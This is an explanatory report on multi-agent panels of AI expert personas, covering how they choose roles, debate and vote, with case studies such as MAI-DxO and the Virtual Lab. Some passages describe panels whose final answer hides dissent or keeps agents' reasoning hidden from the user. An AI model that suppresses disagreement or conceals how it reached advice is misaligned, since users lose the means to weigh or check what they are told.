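# Panels of AI Expert Personas: What They Offer Users and the Risks of Expert Framing

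## What a panel of expert personas is and how it works

A persona panel runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, several times on the same question, each time under a different professional identity. A program might instruct one copy of the model to answer as an experienced cardiologist, another as an economist and a third as a sceptic. In most designs, each copy then receives the others' answers and may revise its own, and a vote or a written summary combines the results into one reply. Developers have built such panels for medical questions, software security, policy analysis, scientific research and consumer choices.

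Writers on this subject use its terms loosely, so this report defines three of them. An agent is one running instance of a language model, with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. An expert persona is an identity that an agent is instructed to adopt, such as "act as an experienced lawyer", an example from *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The moderator is the agent or program that collects the contributions and writes the final answer. Some personas are not experts. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a study of language models in democratic discussion, the personas are viewpoints on a political topic, and each of five agents receives an extra message with instructions to hold its viewpoint consistently.

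Persona panels overlap with multi-agent debate, in which agents answer, read one another's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. But a panel can vote without discussion, and many debates use identical agents with no personas, so a result about debate does not automatically apply to expert personas. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 debate studies published up to July 2025, which contained 151 distinct designs. It reports that agents had no persona beyond the task itself in 53.6% of the designs, but it gives the same figure for designs with at least two different personas. The two numbers can hardly both be right unless roles such as "critic" count as personas in only one of the tallies, so the survey supports only a rough estimate that about half the designs had no personas.

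### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks whether to accept a job abroad. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, includes such a question. The job is an executive post in São Paulo that pays $130,000 plus a $20,000 relocation stipend and requires business-level Portuguese. If the move fails, the user will have spent most of their $15,000 in savings and will come home unemployed. The panel described next is invented, but it follows the steps of published systems.

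The first step is to choose the roles. A developer can fix them in advance, the user can pick them, or a model can propose them. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks a language model for a persona relevant to the task, then asks again with the existing personas listed to avoid duplicates. For a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower, its example personas are Gustave Eiffel, a French citizen and an engineer. In the Virtual Lab, a research system from Stanford, a lead agent called the principal investigator chooses the roles. For a project on the virus behind COVID-19, it created an immunology agent and a computational biology agent, among others (Stanford University, 2025). The choice of roles determines which considerations are likely to come up. A panel on the São Paulo job with no one assigned to think about family may never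 discuss schools or a partner's career.

Next, someone or something has to write each role's instruction. For the job question, three short ones would do:

- "You are an experienced employment lawyer. Examine the contract, the work visa and what happens if the job ends early."
- "You are a financial planner. Examine the pay, the moving costs, the savings and the cost of coming home."
- "You are a career coach for senior managers. Examine the career benefit and whether the language requirement is realistic."

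Published instructions are often this short. Kaesberg and colleagues use a line that begins "Your role:", followed by the persona's name and a brief description. Xu and colleagues specify a field of expertise, a formal role and a responsibility, plus a number to distinguish agents with the same role. The instruction changes the text that the model starts from, but doesn't give it a law library or a professional licence. The next section covers the claim that this draws out better answers.

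Each agent then writes a first answer, seeing only its own instruction and the user's question. The lawyer agent might advise against signing until the contract covers early dismissal, the planner agent against accepting because the savings are too small, and the coach agent in favor of accepting. Some systems skip this step and have one agent draft an answer for the rest to respond to. Kaesberg and colleagues found that agents in that arrangement often just polished the first draft. When every agent wrote its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, rose by about 3.3% on average. The agents ran on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and had expert personas under both arrangements, so the gain came from drafting separately and not from the roles.

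In the discussion, a program copies the agents' answers into one another's inputs and runs the model again. One of the prompts in *UMAS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in multi-agent systems, contains the other agents' responses, an instruction to use them "carefully as additional advice", and the original problem. That prompt assigns no persona. In the job example, with two rounds of discussion after the first answers, the agents would work from the following material.

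| Stage | What each agent receives | What the lawyer agent might return |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Its own role instruction and the question | Do not sign until the contract covers early dismissal |
| First round of discussion | The same, plus everyone's first answers | Accept only if the employer also pays for a return move, since the savings are thin |
| Second round of discussion | The same, plus everyone's revised answers | Accept on two conditions: a paid return move and six months to reach the required Portuguese |
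| Vote | Its role, the question and a numbered list of the three final answers | The number of one answer |

Systems differ in which messages each agent sees. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, 72.2% of designs send every agent's message to every other agent, and 86.1% send messages word for word rather than summarizing them. Xu and colleagues use a chain in which each agent gets the full output of the agent just before it but only the final answers of earlier agents. Kaesberg and colleagues limit each agent's memory to the last two turns to keep the input short. When agents take turns, an early answer can anchor later ones, which can't happen within a round where all agents answer at once.

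A panel can settle on a final answer by vote, by consensus or through a moderator. In the simplest vote used by Kaesberg and colleagues, each agent receives a numbered list of the final answers and returns only the number of its choice, which may be its own answer. A tie leads to another round, and if there is still no winner at the round limit, the first agent's answer stands. In their consensus method, agents state after each message whether they agree, and the discussion stops once more than half, more than two thirds or all of them do. With a moderator, one further call to the model produces the final answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) includes typical instructions for a moderator, one of which is to integrate all perspectives "to form one final conclusion". That instruction leaves little room for reporting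 dissent, so if the planner agent still advised refusal at the end, the user might never learn of it.

Some panels end with a more elaborate step. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a central agent score the experts' arguments and links them in a graph that shows which arguments support or attack which others. The program can then delete one link and recompute the outcome. Applied to the São Paulo question, this would show whether "accept on conditions" still wins without the point about thin savings, but not whether that point is true.

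### Three ways in which panel members can differ

It is common for the members of a panel to differ only in persona. The lawyer, the planner and the coach are then the same model given three different opening paragraphs. In the Virtual Lab, according to a feature in Nature, the two default characters, a principal investigator and a critic, both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and users could add experts by writing simple descriptions. Xu and colleagues ran all their experts on one small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The documentation for OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a feature for software developers, gives an example in which three agents review a piece of code, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. According to the documentation, such agents share the request's model and tools. Across the debate literature, Motger and colleagues found that 81.5% of designs ran every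 agent on the same model, while 27.8% mixed models (the figures overlap because some studies tried both). Those percentages include debates without personas, but it is still reasonable to assume that a panel of experts runs on one model unless told otherwise.

Members can also differ by underlying model, which is called model diversity. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, announced Council, which gives the same research question to a model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI. Each writes a complete report, and a third model, the judge, summarises where the two agree and diverge. The two models differ in how their companies built and trained them, rather than in an assigned role such as "lawyer" or "economist", and a persona instruction cannot reproduce that difference.

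The third possibility is to give the members different tools or documents. In another OpenAI example, two agents run on the same model, but each works only from the notes for a different software release, and a further step combines their findings. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) does something similar for research, using a model to divide the facts about an event into subsets that each represent a person with partial knowledge. In the job example, the lawyer agent might receive the draft contract, the planner agent the user's budget and the coach agent the full job description. The lawyer agent could then report a clause that the other two could not have seen. Without the contract, it can only offer what the model already associates with employment law, which the planner agent can also draw on.

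A system can combine all three, which makes it hard to tell what produced a good result. If a panel pairs a strong model as "surgeon" with a weaker one as "nurse" and beats the weaker model alone, the personas may have contributed nothing. Motger and colleagues make this point about mixed-model debates, where a gain may come from one model's abilities rather than the debate.

### What the user gets to see

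Some panels hide their discussion from the user. xAI's *Multi Agent* documentation, last updated in November 2026, describes a service in which 4 or 16 agents work on a request and a leader agent writes the reply. By default, the user receives only the leader's answer and tool calls. Developers can request the other agents' reasoning and outputs, but only in encrypted form. The documentation describes agents that specialise in parts of the research, not professional personas, but a persona panel can work the same way. The person asking about São Paulo would then read a single recommendation and could not tell whether the panel had agreed from the start or had split two to one.

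Other systems show the user the panel. Microsoft's Council displays both full reports next to the summary so that the user can, in Microsoft's words, "choose the output (or combine insights)". *Perspectra* (2025) lets researchers choose expert agents and chat with them while developing research ideas. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) built *KITA AI* for policy-makers, with agents that represent groups of affected people. They designed it to present the reasons behind each position instead of a single consensus. Expert labels in a hidden panel can affect only the model, but when the panel is visible, a reader who sees "employment lawyer" above a paragraph may also give that paragraph more weight.

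### Terms for comparing a panel with a single assistant

Comparing a panel with one ordinary answer from the same model is unfair, because the panel has had many more attempts. A better comparison is self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times, independently, and taking the most common answer. This involves no roles or discussion, but the answers still differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If a panel of three experts does no better than the most common of three plain answers, the roles and discussion have added nothing (the section on repeated sampling explains why counting helps). Self-consistency suits questions with short answers that a program can match. For open advice, such as whether to move to Brazil, someone must first sort the answers into categories like "accept", "refuse" and "accept on conditions".

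An equal-compute comparison gives a panel and its rival, a set of plain attempts, the same amount of computation and states how it is measured. The São Paulo panel makes three first answers, six revised ones and three votes, which is twelve runs of the model, not counting the choice of roles. Twelve plain attempts would match the number of runs but would probably use fewer tokens, the fragments of words by which companies bill, because each agent in the discussion also has to process the other agents' answers. xAI bills users for the tokens of every agent, including those whose work stays hidden. The amount of computation also depends on how the panel reaches its decision. In the main experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues, panels that voted needed 3.38 rounds on average and panels that sought consensus needed 1.42, so two panels with the same members can differ in computation by a factor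 of more than two.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred questions, it gets about eighty of them right. A panel's vote is not necessarily a calibrated measure of confidence, so three votes to none may not mean the answer is nearly certain. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) treats converting a panel's answers into a probability as a separate problem. One method it tests gives a language model the question, the panel's answers and the most common answer, and asks how likely the most common answer is to be correct. Checking any such method requires questions with known answers, and the São Paulo question doesn't have one.

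The main reason to doubt a unanimous vote is that agents, especially copies of one model, tend to get the same questions wrong in the same way, a problem called correlated errors. If the model has an outdated idea of Brazilian visa rules, the lawyer, planner and coach agents are all likely to build on it. In one example, Kaesberg and colleagues gave a panel a passage on biodiversity and asked what supports drug discovery and "the availability of economic resources". The passage mentions medicinal resources, not economic ones, so the correct response was that the text contains no answer. An economist, an ethnobotanist and a research biologist, all running on one model, discussed the question for three rounds, agreed throughout, and all voted for biodiversity.

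## The view that expert roles produce better answers

People who build persona panels usually give two reasons for expecting better answers. The first is that telling a model to act as a cardiologist makes it more likely to recall what its training data contained about hearts. The second is that agents with different roles check an answer for different faults, so one of them may catch a mistake the others miss. Most panels rely on both recall and error-catching, but either could improve the answers without the other.

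### How a role is supposed to help

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text, based on everything already in its input. In its training data, passages about employment lawyers tend to go on to notice periods, work permits and liability, so putting "You are an experienced employment lawyer" at the top of the input makes the answer more likely to cover those subjects. The person weighing the job in São Paulo asked only whether to accept it, but might learn about early dismissal without having thought to ask. On this account, the role makes the model more likely to mention dismissal rules it could already have explained if asked, without teaching it anything new.

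If recall works this way, a role should help most when the question doesn't indicate the right field. A user who mentions the work visa has already given the model much the same cue that the lawyer role would.

Error-catching doesn't depend on a professional field. An agent with an instruction to look for contrary evidence will tend to produce some, whereas an agent that has just answered a question will mostly produce reasons for its answer. The danger is that a critic objects to right answers as well as wrong ones, and a little algebra shows how much that matters. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of its first answers right, and a critic then repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The critic raises accuracy only if

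*r*(1 − *p*) > *s* × *p*

When *p* is 50%, a critic that repairs a tenth of the wrong answers breaks even if it spoils a tenth of the right ones. When *p* is 80%, there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil, so the same critic must spoil fewer than one in forty right answers to improve the results. A panel that helps a weak model a lot may therefore do little for a strong one, even if its critic repairs and spoils answers at the same rates.

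### The first systems

The idea took roughly its present form in 2023, when Wang and colleagues introduced Solo Performance Prompting in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*. In this method, a single model writes the whole discussion. It names the participants the task seems to need, writes a contribution for each, drafts an answer and revises it based on their comments. One of the tests, Trivia Creative Writing, asked for a story that included the answers to several trivia questions, so the model had to be both coherent and factually accurate. Another used Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a hint and the other has to find the intended words.

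The method did better than an ordinary prompt, a request to reason step by step, and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. GPT-4 benefited, but GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model did not. Using several personas suited to the task also worked better than using a single persona or a fixed set, as one would expect if roles help recall.

Wang and colleagues were cautious about that explanation, noting that an answer can still be wrong when the persona is very specific and that it was unclear how far a persona improves a model's knowledge of a field. They called for dedicated experiments on that question, which the section on single expert labels covers. They also suggested that a leader persona could assemble a "cabinet" of separate expert agents, which is roughly how the Virtual Lab works.

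In *ChatEval*, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a panel of separate agents to judge the quality of text written by other models. The agents had different roles, such as critic, psychologist and member of the general public. To test whether the roles mattered, they gave every agent the same role prompt, which called it an "Annotator" and one of the referees, and left the other prompts unchanged. Both versions used two ChatGPT agents, which took two turns each. The panel with identical role prompts did worse than the panel with different ones and didn't effectively improve on a single agent.

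Because the number of agents and turns stayed the same, extra computation cannot explain that difference. Few later studies of persona panels have such a clean comparison, but the benchmark had only 80 questions, and the model is now several generations old. The different prompts also weren't all expert prompts, since one role was a member of the general public, who has no special field. So the experiment supports giving agents different instructions, but it doesn't show whether those instructions need to mention expertise.

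### MAI-DxO and its five doctors

Microsoft's medical panel, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, has produced much more detailed evidence. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, presented it as a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain the design, in which a single model plays five doctors:

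- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, looking for those that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger plays devil's advocate, pointing out evidence against the favourite and proposing tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
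- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests have valid names and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

None of the MAI-DxO personas is a cardiologist or neurologist. They are named for jobs within a diagnosis, so MAI-DxO mainly tests error-catching and the division of labour, and has little bearing on whether a professional title improves recall. Nori and colleagues suggest that leading models do well on these cases because they already combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. If they are right, adding a specialist title may not improve the models' answers much.

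#### How the panel works through a case

SDBench, the benchmark used to test the panel, turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step investigations. The panel starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or make its one attempt at a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, which revealed which lines of enquiry the original doctors had not followed.

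When the panel commits to a diagnosis, another model scores it against the published one from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the investigation would have cost, at $300 per visit plus the price of each test.

In each round, the five roles discuss the evidence so far and choose one of the three actions. Dr. Test-Chooser looks for tests that distinguish between the possible diseases. Suppose the panel considers two diseases equally likely. A test that comes back positive in 90% of patients with either disease does not change those odds. If a test is positive in 90% of patients with one disease and only 10% of patients with the other, a positive result raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 90%. Dr. Stewardship then considers whether a cheaper test, or a question to the patient, would provide the same information.

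Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, kept pursuing antibiotic poisoning as the cause. It ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that the patient had been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the patient admitted to drinking it, and a toxic alcohol test supported the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

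#### The panel against the same model alone

Across all 304 cases, the difference was much smaller than in the hand sanitizer case. The costs in the table are for medical visits and tests. Running the model itself cost about 15 cents per case.

| System, all running on o3 | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone, with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
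| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a further panel choosing the final diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone, a difference of about ten cases. This gain was not statistically significant, but the panel's 40% saving in medical costs was. Accuracy on o3 rose significantly only when several panels worked independently and another panel picked the best diagnosis. That version involves a lot of repeated sampling, so its 85.5% accuracy is even weaker evidence about the effect of the roles.

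Weaker models gained more from the panel. Across all the models Nori and colleagues tested, from six developers, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. The improvement was significant for every model except o3 and the smaller o4-mini, for which the panel mainly saved money. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the structure to keep track of competing diagnoses, and that o3 and o4-mini already scored too high to gain much. This pattern is consistent with the break-even condition above.

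None of these comparisons removed only the roles. The model without the panel received a short prompt that called it a diagnostic assistant and told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. The panel got the five roles as well as a running list of three diagnoses, a limit on tests per round, a search for contrary evidence and a review of costs. The variants of MAI-DxO changed the budget, the permitted actions or the number of panels, but all of them kept the roles. The short prompt doesn't mention cost, so part of the saving may have come from telling the panel to be economical.

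A direct test would replace the five doctor roles with plain instructions, such as "list the three most likely diagnoses" and "look for evidence against the first", and run the same cases. If accuracy held up, the procedure would explain the panel's results, but a drop would be good evidence that playing a doctor adds something to the instructions.

#### The 2026 results against physicians

A new version of the study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its main tests now used GPT-5, and one model still played all five doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with the finding that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

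The physicians also had better conditions than in 2025, when 21 physicians worked without search engines or other outside help and averaged 20%. Antipov (2026) reports in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, an article on a Russian security news site, that the panel got 83.2% of the 304 journal cases right. Physicians with access to reference works and the internet got 36.1%, and those without got 22.3%.

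GPT-5 without the panel got 78.9%, so the model alone accounts for about 43 of the 47 percentage points between the panel and the better-equipped physicians, and the panel procedure accounts for about 4. The panel did beat the physicians, but the result is mostly evidence about GPT-5. The physicians were also generalists, hospital doctors and emergency doctors working alone. In ordinary practice, a team or a specialist would often take over cases this hard, and the study didn't compare the panel with either.

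A second set of 325 cases came from patients admitted through emergency departments. These cases were more typical of everyday medicine, and the gap was smaller, with the panel at 80.3% and the physicians at 46.8%. *SDBench*, the benchmark's public page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the hospital records behind such cases as closer in form to discharge summaries. The panel's lead on these cases makes it harder to attribute the first result to the rare diseases in a famous journal. But the comparison is still between a panel and people, so it can't separate the effect of the roles from that of the model.

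Without a budget, the panel's investigations cost about $5,431 per journal case, more than the physicians' $4,725. Tighter budgets lowered the cost to $2,241 with 80.9% accuracy and to $1,303 with 79.6%. Even the cheapest version was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone, which is perhaps the best practical argument for the design. A hospital would care about that saving whether it came from the doctor roles or from the instructions they were given.

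字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, retells one of the study's examples. Over several months, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. The panel connected the bleeding gums with a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, considered scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

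The same article reports that, when the researchers reviewed some of the cases, GPT-5 and o3 alone had sometimes kept an initial diagnosis for too long. Dr. Challenger is meant to prevent that, so the example fits the error-catching explanation well. But it is only one case, and one where the panel did better. A net gain of 4.3 points means about 13 more correct diagnoses out of 304, which could be the difference between many cases that the panel corrected and others that it got wrong when the model alone was right.

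### AI Consilium and the value of a synthesis

MAI-DxO's roles correspond to stages of a diagnosis. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) instead built panels from medical specialties, an approach closer to the recall idea. They scored the panel's work after a specialist's first opinion and again after the discussion.

For each case, a model chose up to five clinical roles, such as infectious disease or neurology, and named one as the lead. Every role received the same case and wrote an opinion without seeing the others. The model then combined the opinions into a shared report. Each role voted to accept the report or stated its objections, and a moderator checked the objections against the case and revised the text. After at most five rounds, a last step produced the final opinion, including any remaining disagreement.

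Bokov and colleagues ran the procedure on 190 held-out cases with each of eight models. A single model played every part in each panel, so the results don't depend on mixing models. An automated judge scored the texts from 0 to 3 on several criteria. The researchers had calibrated the judge against six physicians' ratings of other cases.

When the models followed a structured format, the final synthesis scored higher than the lead role's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The largest increases were in putting the clinical problems in the right order, staying faithful to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently. Discussion could plausibly improve all three. For example, a neurologist agent may start with the nerve symptoms because of its role, and a second agent can point out that the infection is more urgent.

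The synthesis had several other advantages over that first opinion. In the final step, the model could draw on up to five opinions and at least one round of criticism. A five-role panel that agreed in the second round would need 18 runs of the model (five opinions, a shared report, ten votes, a revision and a final text), while the lead role's opinion needed one. The complete structured procedure averaged about 133,000 tokens per case.

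The comparison also lacked a version in which a model wrote five opinions without roles and merged them. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their review of earlier work, writing that medical panels usually change several things at once and that a role label doesn't amount to real specialization. They therefore want evaluations to separate the effects of additional sampling, different roles, merging and discussion (a later section compares panels with independent answers at equal cost).

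The votes are another reason for caution about the specialist labels. With structured reports, roles played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol objected to the first report 8.4% of the time on average, while roles played by Qwen3.5-27B objected every time. Both models worked on the same 190 cases, but each reviewed its own reports, and GPT-5.6-Sol's were better. Even so, specialists who all reject every first report are probably not using much specialist judgement. It seems more likely that Qwen3.5-27B finds something to criticise when asked for a review.

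The judge's scores are also approximate. After calibration, they differed from the physicians' ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale three points long. A consistent improvement on five criteria is stronger evidence than a small difference on any one of them, but a single judge could also give higher scores to longer or more thorough reports on all five.

### The Virtual Lab's scientists and their tools

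In scientific research, it is harder to separate the effect of a role from everything around it. In 2025, Swanson and colleagues described in Nature the Virtual Lab, where a principal investigator agent leads a critic agent and scientist agents that it chooses. A human researcher set the goal and gave high-level feedback. The task was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

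The agents discussed broad decisions in team meetings, where each scientist contributed in turn, the critic looked for weaknesses and the principal investigator summed up. For narrower jobs, such as writing code, one agent worked with comments from the critic. The team decided to modify existing nanobodies instead of inventing new ones, and planned a procedure around three specialised programs. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, could suggest promising mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how a nanobody and the virus's spike protein would fit together, and Rosetta estimated how strongly they would bind.

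The procedure produced 92 nanobody designs, which researchers then tested in the laboratory. Two of them bound better to a recent variant of the virus, JN.1 or KP.3, while still binding strongly to the original spike protein. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the discussion that led to the designs.

The choice of programs bears most directly on the view that expert roles help. An agent with the role of computational biologist might well bring up AlphaFold-Multimer sooner than a general assistant would, and the role would then have helped the model recall a useful tool. But the experiments compared new nanobodies with older ones, not a team of scientist agents with a single agent that had the same goal, three programs and human feedback. The three programs also did much of the scientific work once the plan was in place. Without access to them, a "computational biologist" could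 have described a good procedure but could not have produced a reliable estimate of binding.

### Panel-like exchanges inside one model

Evidence from models with no assigned role also supports the designers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026) argues that these texts often resemble a conversation. The model asks a question and answers it, shifts to another perspective, disagrees with what it has written and then tries to reconcile the two positions.

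Its experiments suggest that this habit helps models reach correct answers. In one, the researchers trained base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, and rewarded them only for correct answers. Conversational behaviour still increased. In another, they first trained some models on reasoning written as dialogue and others on reasoning written as monologue. The models that started with dialogue then improved substantially faster. Both groups had seen worked reasoning, so the advantage appears to come from the dialogue form.

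If training for accuracy alone produces something like an internal critic, then criticism from a different perspective probably does help a model reason and catch errors. This is much weaker evidence that professional titles help, because no one told these models to act as a lawyer or an immunologist.

The finding also creates a difficulty for designers who want to build panels on reasoning models, because a model that already argues with itself before answering may gain less from an external critic such as Dr. Challenger. MAI-DxO's results are consistent with this, since the panel improved accuracy least on OpenAI's reasoning models. They are equally consistent with Nori and colleagues' simpler explanation that those models were already right most of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare a panel's gains on a reasoning model and an ordinary model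 with the same starting accuracy.

### What changed along with the roles

The panels in these studies mostly ran on one model at a time, so their gains can't come from combining different models, but extra steps and tools can often explain them.

| Work | What else differed besides the roles | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Solo Performance Prompting, against other prompts | The model also wrote and revised a discussion | Discussion with personas helps, and personas fitted to the task do better than fixed ones |
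| *ChatEval*, different against identical prompts | Nothing: the agents and turns stayed the same | Different instructions help, whether or not they mention expertise |
| MAI-DxO, against the same model alone | A list of diagnoses, a limit on tests, a cost review and consistency checks | The whole procedure saves money, and raises accuracy most on weaker models |
| AI Consilium, synthesis against first opinion | More opinions, rounds of review and a final rewrite | A synthesis improves on one agent's first opinion |
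| The Virtual Lab, new against older nanobodies | Protein software and human feedback | Agents with good tools can plan useful research |
| Societies of thought, dialogue against monologue | No assigned roles on either side | Back-and-forth reasoning helps a model learn |

The evidence that expert roles help a model catch errors is stronger than the evidence that they help it recall knowledge. *ChatEval*, MAI-DxO's case histories and the training experiments all suggest that making a model look at a problem in more than one way helps. The most direct support for better recall is the advantage of fitted personas in Solo Performance Prompting, but the researchers who found it said it was still unclear how far a persona improves a model's knowledge of a field. A developer with limited time would probably do better to write a precise instruction for the critic than an impressive biography for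 the cardiologist.

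## The view that repeated sampling explains the gains

A panel of three experts that answers once and revises twice runs the model nine times before voting. Sceptics argue that the extra runs, rather than the roles or the conversation, account for most of the improvement over a single answer. If they are right, a developer could replace the panel with self-consistency and lose little or nothing. MAI-DxO fits this view in one respect, since its accuracy on o3 rose significantly only when several panels worked independently. But most of the research behind the argument concerns debates without personas, so it is more direct evidence against the value of discussion than against the value of roles.

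### Why counting answers helps

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority vote of three answers is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. The first case has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343. The second can happen in three ways, each with a probability of 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, which adds 0.441. The vote is therefore right about 78% of the time. A majority vote of nine is right about 90% of the time, even though no answer draws on any other.

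If the errors coincide fully, all nine answers are right or wrong together, and the vote is still right 70% of the time. Real models fall in between, because some questions are harder than others and the errors are concentrated on the hard ones. Each row of this table describes a model that is right 70% of the time on average.

| How the errors fall | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
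|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of being right on every question, independent errors | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 90% chance on half the questions, 50% on the rest | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Always right on half the questions, 40% chance on the rest | 70% | 68% | 63% |
| Errors coincide fully | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the second row, voting raises accuracy on the easier half of the questions to nearly 100% but leaves it at 50% on the harder half, so overall accuracy never passes 75%. In the third row, the model is usually wrong on the harder half, and voting makes it wrong there more often.

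Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a framework for comparing multi-agent systems with cheaper alternatives, expresses the overlap between answers as an effective number of independent ones. If *K* answers have a correlation of *ρ* (0 for independent errors, 1 for errors that coincide fully), they are worth

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. At a correlation of 0.5, nine answers are worth 1.8, and no number of answers is ever worth more than two. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes.

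Voting can also fail because random sampling makes the individual answers worse. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, on 150 school maths problems. A single answer was right 90.7% of the time, while a vote of three was right only 74.7% of the time. The model always chose the most likely next word for the single answer, but it chose partly at random for the vote so that the answers could differ, and some of its arithmetic went wrong. Hu and colleagues suspect a badly chosen setting for the randomness, which is easy to fix, but a developer who didn't check would have paid more for worse answers.

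### What a discussion costs in plain answers

An independent answer costs the tokens in its prompt plus the tokens the model writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts a whole debate into the number of independent answers, *k*, that would use the same number of tokens:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents and *T* is the number of rounds, counting the first answers as round one. *r* is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For a 100-token question and a 400-token answer, *r* is 400/500, or 0.8. The first term counts the model runs. The second counts the extra reading, since each agent reads *K* − 1 messages in every round after the first, and each message uses *r* times as many tokens as an independent answer.

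With three agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.8, the debate uses the equivalent of 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 18.6 independent answers. The fair comparison for such a panel is therefore a vote among about 18 plain answers, not three or nine. If errors were independent and each answer had a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote among 17 answers would be right about 96% of the time. The panel on the São Paulo job also has three agents and three rounds, and its three final votes would add to the total.

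The figure rises to 23.4 if each agent also rereads its own last answer, and to 30.6 if the program sends every message from every earlier round. A long document in the prompt lowers it, because the model would have to read the document for each independent answer too. At *r* = 0.2, the original three-agent debate uses only as many tokens as 11.4 independent answers. The formula counts reading and writing equally, but companies usually charge less for the tokens a model reads, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens.

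### Why talking creates no new evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds a theoretical argument for the sceptics' view, proving that agents who all hold the same evidence, as the members of a typical panel do, cannot create more evidence by talking.

The proof starts with the material that all agents share and whatever each agent holds privately. Suppose that the private material, taken together, adds nothing about the correct answer to what the shared material already contains. Every message depends only on the shared material, the sender's private material, earlier messages and chance. The transcript is therefore a reworking of those ingredients. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that reworking data cannot increase its information about anything else. In symbols,

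if *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *X*shared) = 0, then *I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*shared) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ are the agents' private materials, *H* is the transcript and *I* measures information. A perfect reasoner with the question and the transcript could do no better than a perfect reasoner with the question alone.

The words "taken together" matter because some pieces of information are useful only when combined. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two tosses don't help, but all three give the answer. These agents have a good reason to talk, as does a lawyer agent that holds the only copy of the contract.

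A role instruction usually gives an agent no such reason, because "You are a financial planner" contains no evidence about whether this job is worth taking. A role can provide evidence when the user chose it because of facts about the case. If a doctor adds a toxicologist to the panel because the patient worked with solvents, an agent can infer some of what the doctor knows from that choice.

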